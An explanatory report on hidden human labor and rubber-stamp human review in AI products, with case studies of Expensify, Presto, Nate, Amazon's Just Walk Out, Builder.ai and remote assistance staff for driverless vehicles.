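# Hidden human labor and nominal human review in deployed AI

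## What counts as automated, and two ways the claim can be false

A task is automated when a machine completes it without anyone having to act. Many products sold as artificial intelligence (AI) are only partly automated because paid workers do part of the job, and customers can rarely see which part. Some providers credit the software with work that people do. Others promise human review, but the reviewers approve nearly everything the software produces. These claims mislead customers, investors, and the regulators and accident investigators who need to know what a system can do without help.

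An employee photographs a restaurant receipt for an expense claim, and her employer has to record the merchant, date and amount. In a fully automated system, software reads the photo and files the entry. In a mixed system, the software files the entries it reads with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. The company could also have a person type in every receipt, or have software fill in the form and a person click "approve" each time without looking at the photo. The employee sees much the same thing on her phone in all four cases.

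Suppose the software misreads 15 of every 100 receipts, and a person who actually looks at a receipt always reads it correctly. Suppose also that the mixed arrangement passes 30 of the 100 to people, including 14 of the 15 misread ones.

| Arrangement | Receipts a person acts on | Correct entries |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads every receipt | 0 | 85 |
| Software passes doubtful receipts to a person | 30 | 99 |
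| A person types in every receipt | 100 | 100 |
| A person clicks "approve" on every entry without looking | 100 | 85 |

Clicking "approve" without looking takes a human action on every receipt and leaves in all the errors of full automation.

The error rate in the example is realistic. In *Mastering Accuracy*, a post about Expensify's receipt scanner, the company executive Daniel Vidal writes that even the best text-recognition software gets only about 85% of real receipts right, since many are crumpled or have a handwritten tip. He adds that customers stop using a scanner that is right less than 99% of the time, so Expensify sends a receipt to a person whenever its software is not highly confident. Thousands of people are available around the clock for this work.

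In November 2017 Quartz reported that a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had found Expensify receipts there for strangers to transcribe. One was a hotel invoice with the guest's name and bank account number. Expensify had promoted its receipt scanner as a technology called SmartScan. Its chief executive, David Barrett, did not deny that people transcribed receipts. He said the postings were part of a test that affected a tiny fraction of users, and acknowledged that the company had used people since 2009. The later post advertises the human checkers as a strength that competitors have failed to copy.

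### Work before deployment and work during operation

Every AI product relies on some human work, so whether a claim of automation is true depends on when people did that work. A company can pay ten thousand people to label training pictures and still truthfully say that software alone read today's receipt. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied people who do small online tasks for AI companies, using an inventory of the platforms that hire them, 908 questionnaire responses from workers on a French platform, and interviews. Much of the work was what they call preparation, such as recording sentences for a voice assistant to learn from or drawing a circle around each tomato in salad pictures. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, group this preparation of data with the evaluation of models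 as "AI data work".

Some writers reject this distinction. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an account of a year inside a robotics laboratory, treats machine autonomy in general as a performance that hidden workers sustain. Its examples include engineers who spent days repairing a humanoid robot and a conference demonstration in which the robot hugged a speaker while a hidden operator controlled its movements through a headset. Grouping these examples may be right for questions about credit and pay, but they differ as evidence about the machine. The engineers had finished their repairs before the robot moved, whereas the hug depended on the operator as it happened. If repair and programming counted against autonomy, no machine would qualify as autonomous, and the term could not distinguish between products.

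A workable test of whether a task counts as automated is whether someone could change the outcome of the case at hand before it took effect. Knowing whether the human work came before or after a product's launch is not enough, because companies keep collecting training data long after launch. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a transcriber who had spent six months comparing recordings from a virtual assistant with the software's transcripts and correcting them. Users did not know about her and had good reason to object on privacy grounds, but the assistant had already responded by the time she listened, so her work does not make it false that software responded. By contrast, at Julie Desk, a French startup with an email assistant for scheduling meetings, a person approved each reply before it went out. Amazon drew on a similar distinction when it said that the workers behind its Just Walk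 Out stores were labeling data, a dispute the next section discusses.

### Hidden human labor and nominal review

*Hidden human labor* is work that people do while a product is running and that the provider attributes to software or does not disclose. *Nominal review* is formal human sign-off that hardly ever changes an outcome that should change. Hidden labor makes the machine's part look larger than it is, and nominal review does the same for the person's part.

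The words "that should change" matter because a reviewer who approves 999 of 1,000 outputs may be doing the job perfectly, if the one rejected output was the only wrong one. A nominal reviewer would approve that one too, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) asks separately whether a person has real influence over particular cases in a decision system and whether a person appears to. It leaves out the people who design and train the system, on the ground that including them makes it hard to draw meaningful lines. It uses "faux automation" for a system that looks automatic but is steered by people. The reverse, where a person appears to have influence but doesn't, is "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design habit of keeping an obsolete feature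 as ornament, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. That category is wider than nominal review, since it includes a fully automated chatbot that passes for a person, and a motor vehicle office clerk who delivers a refusal but has no power to change it. Closer to nominal review is "quasi-automation", which Wagner (2019) defines in *Liable, but Not in Control?* as including people only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. He finds it debatable how much the human decides in partly self-driving cars, in police searches of airline passengers picked out by an algorithm, and in content moderation on social media.

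One product can have both faults. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe Google's Duplex, a service that telephones restaurants to book tables, as a case where people passed as a machine and the machine passed as a person. At first, Duplex did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later told *The New York Times* that people had placed about a quarter of the calls.

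The best-known ancestor of such products is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that toured Europe and America for about 85 years from the late eighteenth century with a human player hidden inside. Amazon took the name for its marketplace, which has been closed to new customers since July 30, 2026. In The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor writes that language models can now do many of the simple tasks that people once did there, and concludes that the era of humans pretending to be machines is over. She may well be right about transcribing receipts, but the robot that hugged the speaker suggests that the practice will continue in machines that have to move around.

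Researchers and activists have coined several related terms, not all of which concern deception. The activist Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" does. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* applies it to human labor hidden behind the appearance of a robot or an AI tool. "Ghost work", from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, refers to the low-paid people who label data, handle odd cases and fix errors behind online platforms. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's "heteromation" describes technology that depends on human labor while devaluing it. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 current and former cashiers about self-checkout, where unpaid customers do the cashier's scanning and the remaining staff fix problems and watch for theft. Customers know that they are doing the scanning. This research is mainly about who does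 the work and on what terms, and it overlaps with the subject of hidden labor only where the provider's account of the work is false or missing.

### Why human backup is often good engineering

In the receipt example, sending the 30 doubtful receipts to people cut the errors from 15 to one, and people did not have to handle the other 70. A designer who knows where the software is weak and assigns a person to those cases has usually built a better product than one who insists on full automation. Developers can also learn what to build by having people do the software's job first. Julie Desk's founders answered every scheduling request themselves for eight months before they had an algorithm, to see which patterns recurred. Since the 1980s, researchers have run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a person secretly operates a system that the test subject believes is automatic, to study how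 people use a machine before it is finished. Tubaro and colleagues therefore do not treat every case of people imitating software as fraud.

The provider is at fault for misdescribing the human role or failing to disclose it. Someone may be content for software to read a medical receipt but object strongly to a stranger reading it, and she cannot make that choice if she does not know about the stranger. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that a false account misdirects complaints. Users who think an algorithm removed their post will demand less automation, when the mistake may have come from an overworked moderator. With nominal review, the complaint reaches a person who cannot or will not act on it, so the user only appears to have an appeal.

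### "Human in the loop"

Companies and regulators usually describe a person's role in an AI system with the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase has a fairly definite meaning in engineering. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a human operator who is a crucial part of an automated control process and handles supervision, exceptions and maintenance. The phrase is now used more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. A company can therefore use the same phrase for a worker who authorizes the system's actions and for one who only supplies corrections to train a later model.

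*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a common distinction between three human roles: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision is the strongest control, but it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and a person who sees only overall performance learns of harm to individuals late.

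Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want writers to use the "in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. In a robot, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a person placed in that loop can change what the robot does next. Among colleagues, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed, normally with no expectation of acting. They argue that a system that ranks patients or assesses loan applications has no return path like the robot's, so the phrase suggests control when the person may only be receiving information. They do accept that there is a loop when human feedback improves a model, but nobody designed those loops for oversight. They call the loose usage "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

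They also point to a legal incentive for providers to mention a human. Some protections in the European Union's data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", although European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

The paper makes an argument and reports no new measurements, and its criticism of the metaphor goes further than it needs to. A reviewer can stop a wrong loan decision even if nobody can draw the process as a circle. The paper's closing questions are more useful: Does the person's work belong to training or to live decisions? If it belongs to live decisions, what effect is the person supposed to have, and what evidence is there of that effect? Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than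 whichever of the two was better alone, with losses in decision tasks. Adding a person therefore cannot count as an improvement until someone has measured the effect.

### Automation rate and safety case

The *automation rate* is the share of tasks that software completes with no human action. It means little unless "task" and "action" are defined. Investors may put a lot of money into a company because of its claimed rate, and US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud over claims of this kind.

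People help with the 30 doubtful receipts out of 100, so the automation rate is 70% counted by receipt. But each receipt has three fields, and if the software asks for help with only one field on each doubtful receipt, people act on 30 of 300 fields. Counted by field, the same work gives a rate of 90%. Google's figures for Duplex can also give two rates. People placed about 25% of the calls, which gives a rate of about 75%. But a person also stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the software began, and not counting those as automated lowers the rate to about 64%.

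What counts as an action can matter even more. According to one of Julie Desk's founders, the software handled 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20%, while an operator approved every reply. The automation rate is 80% if only corrections count as actions, and zero if approvals count too. When review is nominal, counting approvals gives a rate of zero even though the software determines every outcome, so a low automation rate is poor evidence of human control.

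Similar ambiguities arise in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the maker of a delivery robot cites a year without collisions as evidence that its software is safe. If staff elsewhere advised the robot in difficult spots while its software kept control (known as remote assistance), the record shows how the software and staff performed together, and it gives little assurance that the robot would be safe if the connection failed. A hospital's safety case might instead rely on a doctor to catch the software's wrong doses. If the doctor approves every dose, including the wrong ones, the hospital does not have that safeguard.

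## Products sold as automated while people did the work

In September 2022, the US company Presto Automation began installing a drive-through voice ordering system in restaurants that relied on workers to enter customers' orders. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who typed the order into the restaurant's ordering system. Software then read the order back in a synthetic voice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, described this process in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Customers had no way to notice the worker because they heard only the synthetic voice.

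### How a worker queue operates

That version of Presto's product sent every order to a person, but other mixed systems, such as Expensify's receipt scanner, send only the doubtful cases. The software attempts each request and gives its answer a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The provider sets a threshold, and answers that score above it go straight to the user. The rest join a queue, usually with the software's attempt attached, and the next free worker corrects the attempt or starts again. The system puts the worker's answer into the same format as the software's before sending it to the user, and may also save it as an example for training later versions.

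The provider sets the threshold, so the share of requests that reach people depends on how many mistakes customers will tolerate as well as on how good the software is. A higher threshold catches more errors but gives people more work. Some errors get through at any threshold because the software sometimes gives a wrong answer a high confidence score, as it did with one misread receipt in the earlier example.

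The size of the queue also affects how the provider's costs grow, because the wage bill rises as fast as sales unless better software reduces the share of requests sent to people. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests an hour and sends 30% of them to people, who need two minutes for each. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, or enough for ten people. If the service grows to 10,000 requests an hour, it needs 100 people at the same rate, but still only ten if better software cuts the share to 3%.

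### Why the queue may not shrink

Developers often expect the queue to shrink because the software can learn from the workers' answers. But Gee Lefevre, who became Presto's chief executive in 2024, told Restaurant Business in *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that agents hindered this learning by stepping in too often, which kept the software away from the unusual orders it most needed to learn from. If a worker takes over before the software has finished, developers learn what the customer wanted but not whether the software would have got it right.

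Presto responded with a version called Pure AI, which had no off-site workers. Restaurant Dive reported that a restaurant employee stepped in only when the program detected that it could not complete an order. This let the software attempt more orders, but the restaurant's own staff had to handle the ones it failed.

The queue of cases that need human help can also refill when conditions change. Nate, which claimed its shopping app could buy things on any retail website, told investors that ordinary bots crash whenever a merchant adds a product or permanently changes a site's design. The SEC quotes this warning in its *Complaint* (2025) against Nate's founder. Software that can handle a website today may therefore need human help after the site changes, and every new customer brings cases that the developers have not seen.

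A company can also feel less urgency to improve its software when its workers do the job well. In January 2022 one Presto executive wrote to another that with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern". Messages the next day included a plan to switch to Presto's own system only once the company had "nailed" the human part, so at that point the product's readiness for sale depended largely on the workers.

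### Why providers hide the workers

Investors pay more for a company whose costs will not rise in step with its sales. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) reports that Nate told investors it could scale up because no humans were involved. Presto had a similar reason to play down its workers' role. Its main business was tablets for paying at restaurant tables, but as it prepared to go public, it presented itself as an AI company with a large and growing market.

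Hiding the workers can also help a vendor keep its price up. Restaurants look to drive-through AI to reduce labor costs, and an owner who learns that someone in Manila types in every order may wonder why she doesn't hire a call center instead. Users may also trust software with information they would not show to a stranger.

In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues not to use the phrase "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. The executives then discussed what term to use instead.

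### Nate

The company Nate promised that its app would handle checkout for online shoppers. A user who found sneakers on a retail site could tap "buy", and the app would select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and raised over $42 million from investors. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit.

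The app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while Nate was claiming that AI made the purchases, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, calling the data a trade secret. The SEC adds that he told the automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees, so most of the staff did not know either.

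To check the product before investing, a venture fund had an employee buy something through the app, and the purchase went through. The employee also asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. He replied in February 2020 that, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming a representative set of users, success ranged from 93% to 97%. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

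Saniger's reply contains qualifications that a lawyer could use to defend it, but the employee had asked about human involvement. If the company had no working AI, as the SEC alleges, it is hard to see what could have succeeded 93% of the time. The trial purchase was even less informative to the fund, because it could show that the goods had been ordered but not who had ordered them. The SEC also says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly.

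In June 2021 an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a funding round worth about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. In October a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call center in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life.

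The SEC says that from the fall of 2021 Nate's app completed a significant portion of transactions without manual work, so the figure of zero does not describe the company's whole history. The app used bots, which can read only the websites that developers have trained them on, and which Saniger had earlier dismissed as "dumb bots". The bots made Nate's claim that no people were involved less false, but they did not support its claim that advanced AI did the buying.

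Prosecutors accept that Nate acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. They allege that Saniger presented the automation he was aiming for as if Nate had already achieved it. In June 2022 the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Saniger then maintained that people handled only payment risk, data labeling, training and certain "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

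Saniger has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond. In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, and no court had tested the allegations. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due that September, and a status conference was set for November 5. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain. The court had scheduled a first conference in that case for June 26.

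### Presto

The evidence about Presto is firmer because the company eventually published the share of orders that needed people. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements, which companies file before selling securities, that its voice product eliminated human order taking. But workers were entering every order in the original version of the system built on Presto's own technology. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version, in which workers entered about 70% of orders.

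Presto had meanwhile told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. That figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so Presto counted an order as free of intervention even if a worker in the Philippines had typed in all of it, as long as nobody at the restaurant touched it. With every person's action included, the original version had an automation rate of zero. In January 2023, one executive objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

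That August, the company was still saying that the product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", as Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* reported. By then the SEC was looking into Presto's statements. In October 2023 Presto disclosed that off-site agents entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed an agent. In December it explained that this number came from the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that agents handled every order at most of the others.

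The December filing also reported an average "non-intervention" rate of 85% across the restaurants using Presto's own technology. Only some restaurants reached 95%, so the advertised figure was too high even by Presto's generous definition.

The SEC also found that Presto called the software it sold "our technology", although until September 2022 every unit it had installed ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto had no detailed understanding of how much human help the supplier's system needed. A company can therefore make a false claim about automation partly because it does not understand how its own product works.

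The settlement required Presto to stop violating the law, but the SEC imposed no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary noted. The agency took account of the company's weak finances and its cooperation.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers leave a store without checking out. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In 2024 The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Many readers concluded that workers in India were watching shoppers and ringing up their groceries. Amazon denied this, saying that the workers mainly labeled video to improve the software and checked purchases in only a small minority of visits, when the system could not confidently identify what a shopper had taken.

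Both sides could be describing the same workers. A worker might watch a clip of a shopper at a refrigerator and record that she took one yogurt. That worker helps complete the sale only if the system waits for the answer before charging the shopper. The same answer can be used first to settle the bill and then to train the next version of the system, so work called "labeling" may still have affected the sale.

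The automation rate depends on how many of the reviews came before the bill. If all 700 reviews helped to settle a bill, software completed at most 300 of the 1,000 sales alone, or 30%. If all of them came afterward and changed nothing, the rate could be 100%. If 50 reviews settled bills and the other 650 served only for training, roughly the split Amazon's account suggests, the rate would be 95%.

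The internal target is a reason to doubt that most of the reviews were only for training. A company that needs training examples can choose how many to label, but Amazon apparently wanted far fewer reviews per sale than it was getting. That looks more like a system that needed human help too often. This isn't conclusive, because labeling costs money and Amazon might have wanted less of it for that reason alone. Knowing how many bills waited for a person, and how many of those the person changed, would come much closer to settling the dispute, but neither number can be worked out from the figure of 700.

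### Builder.ai and a false exposure

In 2025 the bankrupt software company Builder.ai became the most famous example of fake AI after news outlets falsely reported that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI assistant, Natasha. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the claim, then interviewed former employees and published a correction, *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*.

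The former engineers described a real code generator that about 15 people built on top of GPT and Claude, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Given a description of a feature, it planned the work, wrote tests, and then produced code. It submitted the code to the project only if the tests passed. A run took several minutes.

Builder.ai also had some 500 to 1,000 outside developers building apps for customers, employed by outsourcing firms in countries including India, Vietnam, Romania and Ukraine. In 2024 the company was working on more than 500 such apps. According to the newsletter, the number 700 likely came from this workforce. But Builder.ai had not hidden that people built its apps. As early as 2021, it advertised that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks".

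The newsletter also explains why the rumored scheme would have made little sense. A programmer secretly answering a customer's request might need 10 to 30 minutes, and the customer would notice the wait. To answer faster, programmers in 2024 would have used a language model themselves, so the company might as well have connected the customer to one directly.

Most of this evidence comes from engineers who had a personal stake, because they feared that the story would hurt their careers. But their account is specific and consistent with videos of the generator that the company released in 2024. The story about 700 impostors had much weaker support. The Financial Times traced it to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record as a reporter. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications picked it up. The engineers' account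 doesn't show how much of a typical customer's app came from the generator and how much came from the outside developers.

Builder.ai may well have misled its investors about its revenue. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to roughly $45 million. These apparent misstatements brought the company down. The story that its AI was fake was easier to remember, and it was easy to believe after Nate and Presto. But a large workforce at an AI company doesn't prove that the company faked its AI without evidence of what the workers did and what the company told its customers about them.

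### Fraud, puffery and acceptable silence

US authorities have pursued false claims of automation under ordinary fraud law. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with earlier ones such as Theranos and Nikola. Theranos ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines instead of the analyzer it had advertised. Nikola released a promotional video that seemed to show a prototype truck driving along a road when it was rolling downhill.

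A false statement to investors becomes a legal problem when it is *material*, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The speaker's state of mind also matters. The SEC alleges that Saniger knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded that they were. Against Presto, it relied on a provision that requires only negligence, so a company can break the law by repeating an impressive number without taking reasonable care to check it.

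*Puffery* is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. When Presto described its products as "next-generation", it said almost nothing testable. A claim to eliminate human order taking, or to complete 95% of orders without intervention, can be tested. Nate used both kinds of language in its investor presentation. The phrase "intelligent automation" would be a weak basis for a case by itself, but Nate also claimed that its neural networks could buy things on websites in the same way as consumers. The SEC alleges that no such working system existed.

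It is harder to judge a provider that says nothing about its human workers. A provider doesn't have to disclose every step in its process, and an expense service that promises only to record a customer's receipts has made no claim about who will read them. Under the provision that the SEC used against Presto, leaving out a material fact is unlawful when the omission makes something else the company said misleading. At restaurants where staff stayed out of 95% of orders, Presto's stated intervention rate was correct, but it still misled investors because Presto did not mention the workers abroad. A provider that answers a direct question about human involvement, as Nate did, has even less freedom to leave such workers out.

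Customers have some protection as well. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has brought civil cases over false AI claims and named its enforcement sweep "Operation AI Comply", according to the National Law Review. Shareholders also sue, and Quinn Emanuel cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. The limits of liability are still uncertain because companies have tended to settle. Saniger's case was the first of its kind to head toward trial.

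### What users did not know

The charges against Saniger concern money that investors lost, but Nate's users had a different reason to complain. A contractor who bought a pair of sneakers by hand had to handle delivery and billing details that the user thought she was giving only to software. If the app delivered exactly what she ordered, she had no reason to suspect that a person had seen those details.

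Amazon's defense of Just Walk Out does not address this kind of objection. Whether a worker's label affected the bill matters a great deal to the claim that the store was automated, but either way the worker saw a video of someone shopping. A provider that is truthful about its automation rate can still owe its users a warning that people may see or hear them.

The warning is useful only if users see it before they share their information, because the provider cannot make a worker forget a home address or a bank account number.

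## Remote staff behind driverless cars and robots

The companies that run driverless cars on American roads employ remote staff to help when a car's software cannot work out what to do. A passenger in San Francisco may never learn that someone in Arizona or the Philippines looked at the street through the car's cameras and suggested a way around a blocked lane. The companies acknowledge that they have such staff but will not say how often the cars need them, and most insist that the staff do none of the driving.

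### One request for help

In February and March 2026, seven companies described the work of their remote staff in letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff behind Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Motional, a robotaxi company with a support center in Las Vegas, described a support session step by step in its letter.

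Suppose a Motional car reaches a pickup area where someone has set out unusual traffic controls. The car stops and sends the center a request, with information about the scene and a plan for getting through it. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a jam on the outside. The software then checks the agent's answer against what the car's sensors currently show, and the car moves only if the way is clear. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

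A Waymo car keeps driving itself while it waits for a remote agent to respond to a request. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves most requests before an agent replies. Otherwise, the agent replies within seconds and returns to a pool that handles requests from other cars. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether a passenger has left a mess, while others require a path around an obstacle. Waymo sends each request to an agent with the right certification.

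The software can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent again suggested merging, and this time the car did. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that in other cases the car stops despite the advice, and a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

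An agent's approval can also allow a maneuver that the software would not have made alone. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents may approve a maneuver outside the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior". The software needs this approval and must still validate the maneuver before carrying it out.

### Where assisting ends and driving begins

Companies defend the word "assistance" by citing J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation, from zero to five. The standard is built around the *dynamic driving task*. The equivalent international text, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines this task as all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the surroundings.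 The task excludes strategic choices such as the destination and route waypoints.

J3016 defines *remote driving* as performing some or all of the dynamic driving task from elsewhere in real time, such as watching a video feed and steering a stuck van out of an alley. *Remote assistance* means supplying information or advice when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, such as telling the van that the alley is a dead end. The system goes on performing the whole driving task while it receives this help.

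Whether remote work counts as assistance or driving affects a car's level of automation. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains that a Level 4 car, which can drive and bring itself to a safe stop without a person, stays at Level 4 during remote assistance but drops during remote driving to Level 1 or 2, where a human is the driver.

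The line between remote assistance and remote driving is least clear when a remote worker identifies an object for the software. J3016 counts detecting and responding to objects as part of the dynamic driving task, yet classifying an object is also a standard example of remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues noted this conflict and said it was unclear how to categorize such help, but they treated it as assistance in their survey.

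The British standards body's definitions do not settle how to classify an agent who tells a car that the light is green. Under BSI (2023), a remote driver "performs or completes" the detection task and has the authority to overrule the automated system. The agent has arguably completed the detection but has no power to overrule the software. The agent doesn't fit neatly under remote assistance either, because BSI says that it includes no part of the dynamic driving task.

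Companies add to the confusion by using their own terms. Zoox calls its staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional told Markey that it does not use remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Some systems involve remote driving by any definition. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) reported that Baidu launched its robotaxis in China with remote operators who could take control if necessary.

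### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey (2026) wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3. He asked what their remote staff could do, where they worked, how often they intervened, and how long messages took to travel between them and the vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its agents were in the Philippines (SFist, 2026). Markey objected that people overseas were influencing American vehicles with information that might be out of date.

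All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. That is the leading finding of the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the letters and on follow-up correspondence. The companies answered other questions unevenly:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can staff control the vehicle's motion directly? |
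|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | No figure | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | Only with a 2 mph tool that it has never used in service |
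| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Waymo had the largest operation among the companies that gave numbers. It told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet will be charging or parked at any moment. The vehicles completed more than four million miles and 400,000 paid trips a week. A specialized team in the United States handles the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

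Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a driver's license from that country. They also learn local American road rules and go through the same kinds of drug tests and record checks as other staff. Markey's office does not consider a foreign license a substitute for a US one, because the rules of the road differ. At the other six companies, every agent had a US license except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability. A license is a fairly crude test of whether someone can interpret an American school bus or a temporary lane closure on a video screen. The accuracy of agents' answers at each location would be a better test, but Waymo has not published it.

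The concern about distance seems weaker. Markey cited research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving worse, but his office acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to study a scene and reply. Sending the images and the reply adds about 0.3 seconds from Arizona and 0.5 seconds from the Philippines. The 0.2-second difference is small compared with those five seconds, during which a pedestrian can step off the curb. Assistance that slow is safe only if the software can deal with the pedestrian by itself, wherever the agent sits.

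The research applies more directly to Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that said its staff may drive. Tesla wrote that they do so only after every other kind of help has failed. A person can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not answer Markey's questions about delay and frequency.

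Several companies said that a vehicle will bring itself to a safe stop if it loses contact with their staff. Markey's office took this as an admission that the vehicles rely on people. The vehicles do need people to finish some trips, but a car that can always stop safely does not need a person to keep it from crashing. However, stopping isn't always safe, and Waymo developed its 2 mph tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward with its wheels at a fixed angle until it is out of traffic. Waymo calls the tool an additional safeguard and says it has never used remote driving, but a person who moves a car this way comes close to controlling its speed and steering.

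Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, delays and reporting. The location of these staff has also become a selling point. Guthrie (2026), in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, reported the trucking company's announcement that August.

### Why the companies withhold the numbers

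Markey asked how often remote sessions occurred and what proportion led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", its automated driving system. Its reasons were that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers and that the rate of requests per mile has fallen as the software has improved.

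Waymo is right that the raw number of requests can mislead. Suppose its cars send 1,000 requests, the software settles 900 before anyone replies, and agents change the car's plan in 40 of the remaining 100. Reporting 1,000 interventions would greatly exaggerate the human role. The proportion that Markey asked for would correct this, but Waymo withheld that too, calling it a trade secret that could show competitors how its engineering was progressing. If people rarely change what the cars do, that proportion would be the best evidence for Waymo's account.

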